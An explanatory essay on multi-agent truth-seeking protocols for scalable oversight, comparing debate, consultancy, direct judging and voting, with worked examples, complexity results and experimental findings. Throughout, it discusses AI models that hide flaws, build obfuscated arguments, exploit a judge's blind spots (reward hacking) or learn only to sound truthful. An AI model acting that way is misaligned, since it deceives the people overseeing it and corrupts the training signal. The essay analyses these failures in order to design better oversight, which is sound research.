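# How to judge a multi-agent protocol for finding the truth

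## What is a truth-seeking protocol?

A truth-seeking protocol is a set of rules for an exchange among AI systems, or between AI systems and people, meant to help someone reach a correct answer they could not reliably have found alone. Research on such protocols belongs mostly to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot fully check. It also draws on the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover without trusting it. The most studied protocol is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

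### The judge's problem

Irving and colleagues order tasks by whether a person can perform them or judge the result. A person can perform some tasks, and a machine can learn these by imitation. For other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person can only recognize success. With still harder tasks, a person remains unsure about an answer even after it is explained, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, and an objection to that objection may be no easier to assess.

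In many such cases one of the AI systems knows the answer, but nobody can simply trust what it says. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Asking the expert to explain its answer does not solve this problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a language model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, and that reading an argument is not enough to decide whether to accept its conclusion if the reader could not have written it.

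An expert can have more information than the judge or more skill, and experimenters reproduce these advantages in different ways. Michael and colleagues let their experts read a story that the judge never sees. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) pair strong models with weaker judge models, which on some tasks have the same information as the experts. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the expert, but not the judge, a calculator. A protocol that makes up for one disadvantage may not make up for the other, because a judge who lacks only a document may just need the right quotation from it, while a judge who lacks skill needs an argument simple enough to follow.

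### The parts of a protocol

The protocol is the set of rules that fixes who speaks when, what the judge sees, how the exchange ends in a verdict, and who earns a reward. The judge is the person or weaker model that gives the verdict and cannot reliably answer the whole question alone. Everyone else who speaks is a participant. In the examples that follow, Alice makes a claim and Bob tests it. Alice and Bob are roles, so a single model can play both under different instructions.

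The transcript is the record of the exchange that the judge sees, and it usually leaves something out. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the participants reason in private before they write their arguments, and the judge reads only the arguments. The rules also determine whether Bob sees Alice's latest statement before he writes his own, or whether both write at once. The verdict may be a choice between two answers or a probability for each. Michael and colleagues' judges, for instance, could report 70% for one answer and 30% for the other.

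Some protocols narrow a dispute until only one small question remains, which the judge answers directly. It is called the leaf question because the dispute follows a single branch of a tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge won't count them, so Alice has to split her total into a figure for each half of the range, say 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. The judge checks only that the two figures add up to 26. Bob, who can count primes, knows that the upper half contains ten and points to it. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob points again, and after six such steps the dispute has narrowed to the number 91, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against her. If Alice had given the true total and honest figures for each part,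 Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

The same scheme can apply to messier work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that defends a social science paper and its code. The system breaks a claim into supporting sub-claims, its opponent picks one to dispute further, and the human judge evaluates only the last sub-claim in the chain.

All of this assumes that the judge can answer the leaf question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current oversight protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgment on every sub-task. That assumption is easy to accept when the leaf question is whether 91 is prime, but harder when it is how much weight an experiment deserves, which experts may disagree about. Breaking up the problem can still help in such cases if the pieces are easier to judge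 than the whole.

### Four protocols and one code change

Suppose an online shop runs on old software, and Alice, an AI system, has rewritten the part that records orders. Her change touches 4,000 lines in sixty files. She claims that it is correct, meaning that the new code meets the written specification on every input. The judge is an engineer who has one afternoon to check the claim. The claim is false, because the shop sells the last item in stock twice when two customers order it at the same moment.

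Under **direct judging**, the engineer works without help. She reads the change, runs whatever tests she has, and decides. She could easily miss the fault in an afternoon's reading, because it appears only when two orders overlap. Direct judging serves as a baseline, since a protocol that does no better than the unaided judge has only added work. Experiments use two versions of it. In one, the judge model receives a question and picks the answer itself. In the other, it sees a finished answer and decides whether that answer is right, as the engineer does with the change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates the two versions in its work on programming problems, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills.

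**Consultancy** adds a conversation with Alice. She argues for one answer and the engineer questions her, but nobody argues for the other side. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. They assign the consultant the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half, so the judge learns nothing from which side the consultant takes. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant defends whichever answer it prefers. The engineer might ask what happens when two orders arrive together. Alice can truthfully reply that the code takes a lock before it reads the stock count, which makes the other order wait, and she can quote the line that takes the lock. But she doesn't have to mention that the code releases the lock too early, so the engineer has to think to ask about that herself. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept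 one model's answer is in the same position, so questioning a chatbot is ordinarily a form of consultancy.

In **debate**, one side's gain is the other's loss, so Bob has a reason to supply what Alice left out. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, both participants see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner. Bob states that the shop can sell its last item twice, and Alice answers that the lock prevents it. Bob replies that the code releases the lock at line 212 and writes the new stock count at line 215. The engineer now has a leaf question that she can settle by reading four lines.

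Published versions of debate differ in ways that matter for a case like this one. Kenton and colleagues' main version (2024) assigns the two sides opposite answers and gives them three rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judge question both sides and end the debate when further argument no longer seems worth the time. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. If Alice's change is correct, being free to agree lets Bob say he found no fault, whereas rules that required him to oppose her would force him to make one up.

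**Group discussion with a vote** has no separate judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and write new ones over several rounds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which N models each produce a first answer. In every later round, each model sees all the answers from the previous round and revises its own. After T rounds, the most frequent answer becomes the group's answer. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) calls the step that turns many positions into one "resolution" and finds that majority voting is the dominant method in groups without a judge.

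*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) applies the procedure to code. Seven models first label a program correct or incorrect without seeing each other's labels. Each then reads the six other verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decides again. On the shop's code, three of the seven might initially notice that the lock is released early. Whether the group rejects the change then depends on whether at least one of the other four accepts the objection before the objectors drop it. The engineer takes no part in the process and receives a tally at the end.

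Much of the literature calls this last procedure "multi-agent debate", although its agents don't argue sides before a judge. Elasky and colleagues treat it as a different method from debate with a judge, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

### Verdicts and rewards

The engineer wants to know whether to accept this particular change. The company that built Alice may want to use the same exchange to train the next version of Alice to write correct code and describe it honestly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw this distinction for oversight in general. A protocol can catch false statements while the model is in use, or it can be a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy.

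Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. Over many repetitions, the model shifts toward whatever scores well, even if the people who designed the scoring intended something else.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a debate becomes such a score. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticizes the solution, and a weaker judge model, which stays the same throughout training, votes eight times. Alice's basic reward is the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder, so a six-to-two vote in her favor gives Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The verdict on that one problem matters only for its effect on the model. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

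A protocol can produce accurate verdicts and still be useless as a source of reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme example they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is already truthful, almost every verdict will be right. But a lie would have received the same score, so training on these scores doesn't favor the truth.

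A more realistic failure starts with a judge who has a blind spot. Suppose the engineer judges changes correctly except that she never notices faults involving simultaneous orders, and two in every hundred changes contain such a fault and no other. Her verdicts are then wrong in two percent of cases. If those verdicts are used to train a model, it gets full reward for code whose only fault is mishandling simultaneous orders. If such code is easier to write, training can turn a rare fault into a common one, and her error rate rises although her judgment has not changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit systematic errors in the scoring. Michael and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones at all and training on their ratings teaches a model only to sound truthful.

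A protocol can also work for training but be too unreliable for a single decision. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of training examples, so a judge too erratic to be trusted on any one decision may still supply a usable reward. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a theoretical guarantee that holds on average over many questions can suffice for training, because it leads to participants who are honest on all but a small fraction of them. Such a guarantee is less useful to the engineer, whose single question may fall in that fraction.

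The two uses also differ in how much each kind of mistake matters. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The engineer has to compare the harm a double sale would do to the shop with the harm of a week's delay.

### What to ask of a protocol

The protocol should reach the right verdict. If Alice's change is correct, she should be able to establish that against any opponent, a requirement formally called completeness. If the change is faulty, the protocol should reject it with high probability, which is called soundness.

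A protocol with a good record against honest mistakes may still let a liar win, and this is harder to judge. Alice may know about the double sale and hide it in an argument so tangled that Bob cannot find the false step, even if he is sure there is one.

It also matters how reliable the engineer has to be as a judge. She may misread even four lines of code, and a protocol that fails whenever she makes a single mistake is of little practical use. Her time may also be more valuable than Alice and Bob's computing time, so how much she has to read and how many leaf questions she has to answer matter separately from how long Alice and Bob work.

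When a protocol is used for training, it also matters whether it rewards honesty and whether that honesty is stable. The protocol rewards honesty if Alice scores higher by telling the truth than by lying. Honesty is stable if neither she nor Bob could gain by switching to another strategy, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add that participants with realistic limits on their computation must be able to reach that equilibrium during training.

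## What makes a verdict sound?

Completeness limits how often a judge rejects true claims, and soundness limits how often she accepts false ones. A protocol needs both. An engineer could avoid rejecting any correct code change by approving every change, or avoid approving any faulty one by rejecting every change, but neither policy would help her team tell correct changes from faulty ones.

### Two errors and two guarantees

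Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates the definition Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave in the 1980s. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability close to 1 if the prover follows the rules, and rejects a false claim with probability close to 1 whatever the prover does. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) uses "completeness error" for the chance of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim, and "soundness error" for the chance of accepting a false claim.

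Completeness requires only that one honest strategy works, while soundness has to hold against every dishonest strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet. No number of failed attacks can establish soundness, so theorists look for a proof.

Debate adds an opponent, and each guarantee then depends on one honest participant. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol's reliability with two numbers, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever Alice does. Soundness in a debate therefore depends on having a Bob who plays well, whereas in an interactive proof the verifier has to expose a false claim through its own questions.

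A protocol's soundness error is the probability that the judge accepts a false claim. The share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many of Alice's claims are false. Suppose the soundness error is 5 percent, the judge accepts every true claim, and Alice makes 1,000 claims. If 900 are false, the judge accepts 100 true claims and about 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the accepted claims are false. If only 20 are false, the judge accepts about one false claim among 981.

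### Repeating a check

A check that often misses a lie can still be useful if the judge can repeat it. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published papers on some question support a certain view. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice lists 66 that she says support the view. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the view, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on her list. A judge who picks one of the 66 at random and reads it catches Alice with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. With 16 independent picks, the chance of missing all the wrongly listed papers is below 1 percent.

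*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the general rule that if a false claim passes one round with probability at most q, it passes all T rounds with probability at most q^T. When q is one half, 20 rounds reduce this bound to about one in a million.

These repetitions don't hurt an honest Alice if all 66 papers support the view and the judge reads them correctly, because she then passes every check. But if the judge misreads 2 percent of papers and rejects the claim after any failure, she passes all 16 checks only 72 percent of the time. Extra checks therefore make the judge more likely to reject true claims as well as false ones, so a review can be too long or too short. Zhang and colleagues account for this by requiring an acceptable review to meet one target for accepting false claims and another for accepting true ones.

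When an honest participant sometimes loses, the judge can go by the majority of several debates instead of rejecting after one loss, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the gap between c and s. Suppose an honest Alice wins 90 percent of debates and a dishonest one wins 20 percent. If the judge goes by the majority of three debates, the honest Alice wins 97 percent of the time and the dishonest one 10 percent. With nine debates, the figures are 99.9 and 2 percent.

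This arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. The engineer who never notices faults involving simultaneous orders will miss the double sale in the ninth debate as she did in the first.

### A ledger of 1,024 entries

In some protocols neither error occurs, at least under ideal conditions. Suppose a charity's ledger lists 1,024 payments, each with a receipt. Alice claims the payments total $84,310, but the receipts add up to $84,010. The judge has time to look at only one receipt.

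The rules are the same as in the prime-counting debate, but with sums of payments instead of counts of primes. Alice loses immediately if her sums for the two halves of a stretch don't add up to her sum for the whole stretch. The debate lasts ten rounds because halving 1,024 entries ten times leaves one entry.

| Round | Entries to split | Alice's sum, first half | Alice's sum, second half | Half Bob disputes | True sum of that half |
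|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 41,700 | 42,610 | 513–1,024 | 42,310 |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 21,100 | 21,510 | 513–768 | 20,950 |
| 3 | 513–768 | 10,400 | 10,700 | 641–768 | 10,550 |
| 4 | 641–768 | 5,450 | 5,250 | 641–704 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 641–704 | 2,640 | 2,810 | 673–704 | 2,660 |
| 6 | 673–704 | 1,310 | 1,500 | 689–704 | 1,350 |
| 7 | 689–704 | 640 | 860 | 697–704 | 710 |
| 8 | 697–704 | 480 | 380 | 697–700 | 330 |
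| 9 | 697–700 | 180 | 300 | 699–700 | 150 |
| 10 | 699–700 | 85 | 215 | 700 | 65 |

The judge asks for receipt 700, sees 65 dollars where Alice said 215, and rules against her. In round 2, Alice spread her error over both halves, but this didn't help her because it gave Bob two false figures to choose from.

**Completeness.** Suppose Alice's total is true and she follows the honest strategy of stating the true sum of every half. The sums of the two halves always add up to the true sum of the whole, so she passes the judge's check in every round, whichever half Bob picks. After ten rounds, her figure for the remaining entry matches the amount on the receipt, so she wins with certainty.

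Suppose Alice's total is false. True sums for the two halves would add up to the true total, not the one she claimed, so either her sums fail the judge's check or at least one of them is false. If they pass, Bob picks a half with a false sum, and the same reasoning applies to that half in the next round. After ten rounds, Alice is left with a false figure for a single entry, which doesn't match the receipt. In the notation of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, c is 1 and s is 0.

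The proof of completeness doesn't depend on what Bob does, but the proof of soundness assumes that he can tell which half is wrong and wants to expose it. If he could only guess, Alice could keep her whole error in one half each time, and he would follow it through all ten rounds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than checking one receipt at random. Repeating the debate would still work in principle, since an honest Alice never loses, but a 99 percent chance of catching the lie would take about 4,700 debates, each ending with a receipt check, and there are only 1,024 receipts. Anyone who can add up the ledger can easily find the wrong half, but in harder problems finding it can take far more computation than either participant has, and a liar can exploit that.

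The judge also has to add correctly and read the last receipt correctly. A mistake in either can reverse the verdict, however well Alice and Bob have played.

The evidence for a verdict must be genuine, and the judge must have access to it. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

Finally, Alice must not be able to revise her figures. If she could change her sum for entries 513–768 after seeing where Bob was looking, she could move the error somewhere else. Irving and colleagues measured the value of such commitments in an image game. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a program trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images when the liar had to name a digit at the start. When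 the liar did not have to name one and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player won on 74.4 percent.

### How far optimal play can reach

The judge could add up 1,024 receipts herself. The method matters more for larger problems, because doubling the number of entries adds only one round. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, too many for anyone to check, but a debate about how many of them are prime needs only 100 halvings to leave the judge with one number to test.

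Irving and colleagues generalized this using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power. It has no separate limit on time, and because a computer can reuse its memory, a PSPACE computation may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the question's length.

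"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimally played debate gives the right answer in a polynomial number of moves. PSPACE includes prime counting, perfect play in board games with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process over exponentially many steps, provided that its state can always be described briefly.

Debate improves on direct judging because the debaters alternate moves. A judge working alone can answer only the questions she can compute quickly. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence, the judge can also settle claims of the form "there is some evidence that passes my check". Those are the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once someone has found them. If Bob may then reply, the claim becomes "there is some evidence that passes my check against every reply". Each further move by Alice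 adds another "there is", and each move by Bob adds another "for every". By a standard result, chains of this kind with a polynomial number of links can express every problem in PSPACE. A debate tests whether such a chain holds.

In Go, for example, the claim that the first player can force a win means that there is an opening move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins. A full justification would have to cover every possible reply at every turn. Alice and Bob can instead play one game, with Alice moving first and a novice counting the score at the end. Alice has a good answer to whatever Bob plays if the claim is true, but Bob can stop her if it is false.

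The theorem doesn't guarantee that the honest side can win with a human judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write both sides' winning conditions as chains of this sort and point out that the two conditions are exact opposites. So with any fixed, deterministic judge, even a foolish one, one side can always force a win. The theorem establishes that each PSPACE problem has some judge with whom the honest side can always force a win. Whether a particular engineer is such a judge is an empirical question, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

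The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. In a game with exponentially many lines of play, a debater may have to explore nearly all of them to find the winning move, which no real AI system could do. So although the theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, it leaves open whether trainable models can play well enough.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that, by a classical theorem, interactive proofs with a single prover cover PSPACE, just as debate does. But that theorem needs the problem in exact mathematical form, and it fails when part of the computation is a call to something opaque, such as a person's judgment. The debate result still holds in that case, which is a large part of the theoretical argument for having a second debater.

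### Every question or most questions

The ledger proof covers every possible ledger. Theorists call this a worst-case guarantee, because it holds even for the question the protocol handles worst. An average-case guarantee covers most questions drawn from some distribution, such as the ledgers charities file in a year, and it can fail completely on the rest.

An average error rate doesn't show whether a protocol's errors are random or always fall on the same inputs. Two protocols might each be tested on 10,000 ledgers with false totals. The first accepts each ledger with probability 1 percent, while the second always rejects 9,900 of them and always accepts the other hundred. Both have an average error rate of 1 percent, but repetition corrects only the first protocol's errors, because the second gives the same wrong verdict each time it checks one of those hundred ledgers. If Alice can work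 out which ledgers those are and choose which one to submit, her false claims will be accepted every time.

Theorems about debate come in both forms. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. They prove that at equilibrium, and under certain assumptions, Alice correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions in the distribution, where ε is a small error allowance. With ε at 0.01, that is more than 95 percent, but the theorem doesn't identify which questions she gets wrong. Li and colleagues replace this with a guarantee for each question. Whatever false claim Alice makes, one run of their protocol catches her with at least a stated probability, which repeating the protocol can raise.

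An average-case guarantee can be enough for training, but it may not be enough when a single verdict carries high stakes, when someone with an interest in the outcome chooses the question, or when new questions no longer resemble the old ones.

A protocol can also combine worst-case and average-case guarantees. In Zhang and colleagues' Self-Proving Models, soundness holds against every possible prover, but the trained model only has to convince the verifier on most inputs. This is reasonable when wrongly rejecting an answer only means a second attempt, while wrongly accepting one does lasting damage.

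### Which questions a protocol can settle

A protocol can easily stay sound by rejecting anything difficult, so any guarantee of soundness must also state the protocol's coverage, which is the range of questions it can settle. A question is in that range if an honest participant can win by arguing for whichever side is true.

Suppose the charity has lost receipt 700. Alice's total may be correct, but if Bob steers the dispute to that entry, she has nothing to show the judge. The protocol stays sound if the judge rejects unproven claims, but a rejection then means only that Alice could not prove her total, not that the total is false.

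Some protocols reject certain true claims on purpose. If Alice claims that 50 of the 99 papers support a view, wrongly counting even one of the 50 would overturn the majority, and checking a few papers at random would probably miss the error. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can defeat her by showing that her argument depends on every one of those papers being counted correctly, even if all 50 do support the view. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also rejects true claims when every workable argument for them is too sensitive to small errors. Alice needs an argument without that sensitivity, which the debate literature calls a stable decomposition, and she may not be able to find one for some true claims.

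Other limits arise because the judge needs steps she can assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher tells the system to search the literature, drop studies with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment, but it is one step among many, and Bob can direct the judge to the step he disputes.

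An AI system may reach its answers by steps no person could assess. The same essay argues that a version people can judge should still exist, and be at most polynomially longer, because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations and a widely held hypothesis about computers would then apply. But that version could still be far too long to use. If it took the square of the number of AI steps, a million steps would become a trillion, and Alice could never write them out.

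Chance is a further difficulty because the halving method works for a simulation only if each step has one correct result, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Human judgment is partly random, since careful people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol allows for this by having Alice predict the probability of each answer. If Bob disputes a prediction, the judge puts that question to people several times and compares the results with the probability Alice predicted.

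For questions a protocol cannot settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a participant who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They imagine a debate limited to 100 moves about a game that may last longer. Alice says that 100 moves cannot settle who wins. The two then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question was answerable. If he cannot, Alice has justified her answer. The rule needs careful balance, because a judge who accepts claims of ignorance too readily will never learn anything. Frequent claims of ignorance would at least be easy to notice. If Alice instead answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, the error would be harder to detect unless Bob could show that she had overreached.

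## How is verdict quality measured with real models?

Researchers test a protocol with real models by running it on questions whose answers they already know. The usual measure of verdict quality is judge accuracy, the percentage of these questions the judge gets right. In most experiments, the judge chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer, so random guessing scores about 50 percent.

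An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. It also depends on how often Alice argued for the truth, so it partly reflects Alice's behavior rather than the quality of the protocol.

### What to compare accuracy with

The simplest baseline is direct judging, which works well when the judge has the same information as the participants. But when experimenters hide a text from her, almost any protocol that passes her a few quotations will beat direct judging, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it too weak a baseline for judge accuracy. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues added a second comparison in their 2024 experiments, in which the judge reads the whole text herself. Her accuracy in that condition is a rough ceiling for what the protocol could achieve.

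Consultancy, in which a strong model helps the judge without an opponent, may not be a fair test of what Bob contributes when experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores only 50 percent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating this baseline shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also concede that the baseline is probably weak.

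If the consultant may choose its own answer, the judge's accuracy mostly reflects how often the consultant is right. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, the consultant chose correctly on 88 percent of questions about a hidden text, 84 percent of questions without one, and 71 percent of questions with images. A judge who always believed the consultant would have scored exactly the same. That judge would in effect be running OpenTrust, and would outscore many real attempts at oversight as long as the model happened to be truthful.

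Another baseline, double consultancy, shows the judge a consultant for each side but doesn't let the two respond to each other. It separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge AI advice, notes that the paper that introduced double consultancy found it the strongest of its baselines.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to score the agent instead of the judge. Their agent score difference, or ASD, measures how much more an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. To compute it, they run the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p_T is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer.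 The agent's score in each run is the logarithm of the probability it won for its side, so

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Suppose the engineer believes Alice with probability 0.8 when she is telling the truth and 0.6 when she is lying. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. With natural logarithms, the truthful score is −0.22 and the lying score is −0.51, so the ASD is about 0.29. A positive ASD means that Alice scores higher by being honest, zero means that honesty makes no difference, and a negative value means that she scores higher by lying. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so both logarithms and the ASD are 0, however truthful the model is.

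Direct judging also has an ASD, although the judge never hears the agent. If she gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 on her own, an agent would earn log 0.7 for siding with it and log 0.3 for siding with the false one. An agent trained on this score would learn to repeat what the judge already believes. Direct judging can serve as a baseline even when the judge lacks information that the agent has, because the ASD measures the agent's incentive.

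ASD ranks debates in the same order as the judge's probability for the true answer when two copies of one model argue opposite sides and each writes without seeing the other's latest statement. If the copies swap sides, the judge still reads one copy defending the truth and an identical copy defending the falsehood, so she reaches the same verdict. If she gives the true answer probability p, then p_T is p and p_F is 1 − p. The ASD is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), which rises with p.

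This no longer holds if the debaters speak in turn, because swapping sides changes whether the truthful debater speaks first. It also fails if one debater argues better than the other. In consultancy, the judge has a different conversation depending on which side the consultant takes, so neither probability determines the other.

Suppose a debate leaves the judge with probability 0.6 for the truth. Its ASD is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the consultancy with 0.8 and 0.6, the judge gives the truth 0.8 when the consultant is honest and 0.4 when it lies. If a coin toss decides the consultant's side, the average is also 0.6. But the ASD of that consultancy is only log(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, because the judge gives a liar's answer 0.6 there and only 0.4 in the debate.

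With the logarithm, the score becomes infinite if a judge ever gives an answer probability zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the Brier score in their experiment, which is based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F) and runs from −2 to 2. The debate and the consultancy in the example both score 0.4 with this formula. When a coin toss assigns the sides, the Brier version of ASD contains the same information as the judge's average probability for the truth. Its advantage over judge accuracy is therefore that the experimenter doesn't have to assume how often the agent will lie.

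### An experiment with arithmetic questions

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school word problems, each with its correct answer and a plausible wrong one written by a model. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model. They tested five set-ups for the agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They also tested a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one side and cannot ask questions, as a stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings.

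| Protocol | Average ASD (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Direct judging | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate ranked first, but only slightly ahead of direct judging. When the results are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 81 percent on its own and about 85 percent after a simultaneous debate. Results did not differ significantly between debaters writing at once and in turn, or between debates of two turns and four. The problems were simple, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that longer debates might help with harder ones.

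Consultancy did much worse than direct judging, in which the judge gets no help. By the paper's formula, the judge's probability for the agent's answer was at most 18 points higher when the answer was true than when it was false. With direct judging, the difference was 62 points. The judge was fairly good at these problems on its own, but talking to a consultant drew it toward whichever answer the consultant defended. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself makes the judge easier to manipulate, because Propaganda has no conversation and did far better.

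But consultancy and Propaganda also used different prompts. The consultant's prompt said that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct. The agents in Propaganda and debate had a milder prompt that asked them to argue as well as they could and to look for an interpretation that made their answer right. Some of the gap between consultancy and Propaganda may come from this difference in wording.

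The method depends on models lying when an experimenter tells them to. Developers train these models to be honest, so they may argue half-heartedly for a false answer, which makes lying look less rewarding than it would be for a model with its own reasons to deceive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate dishonest behavior reasonably well. They also note that an average ASD can hide a few questions on which lying is strongly rewarded, and suggest that future tests report the worst values too.

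### The debate experiments of 2024

Two earlier experiments shaped much of what researchers expected from debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The participants, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Every protocol had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so that debate could not win simply by giving the judge more to read.

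Model judges were right 48 percent of the time alone, 54 percent with consultancy and 76 percent with debate. Human judges scored 60, 78 and 88 percent, respectively. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92 percent, so debate recovered over half of the accuracy that model judges lost by not seeing it.

Quotations from the hidden story can explain much of that gain. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who lacks skill. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, some with a hidden text and others on mathematics, logic, science or images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged.

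Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every set, but its results against direct judging were mixed. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though letting the judge read the text worked better still. When there was no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better alone.

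Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the arguing model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, and found a difference that overall accuracy didn't show. In consultancy, the model convinced judges about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, judges accepted slightly fewer of its correct answers but rejected far more of its wrong ones. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, consultancy would reinforce the model's existing mistakes more than debate would.

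### When the model defends its own answer

Elasky and colleagues dropped assigned sides in their May 2026 paper. A proposer model solves a problem and argues for its solution, a critic model decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge model labels the solution correct or incorrect. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic cannot help just by quoting something the judge can't see. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one.

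The main baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. Another version of debate stops after the opening statements to test whether rebuttals matter.

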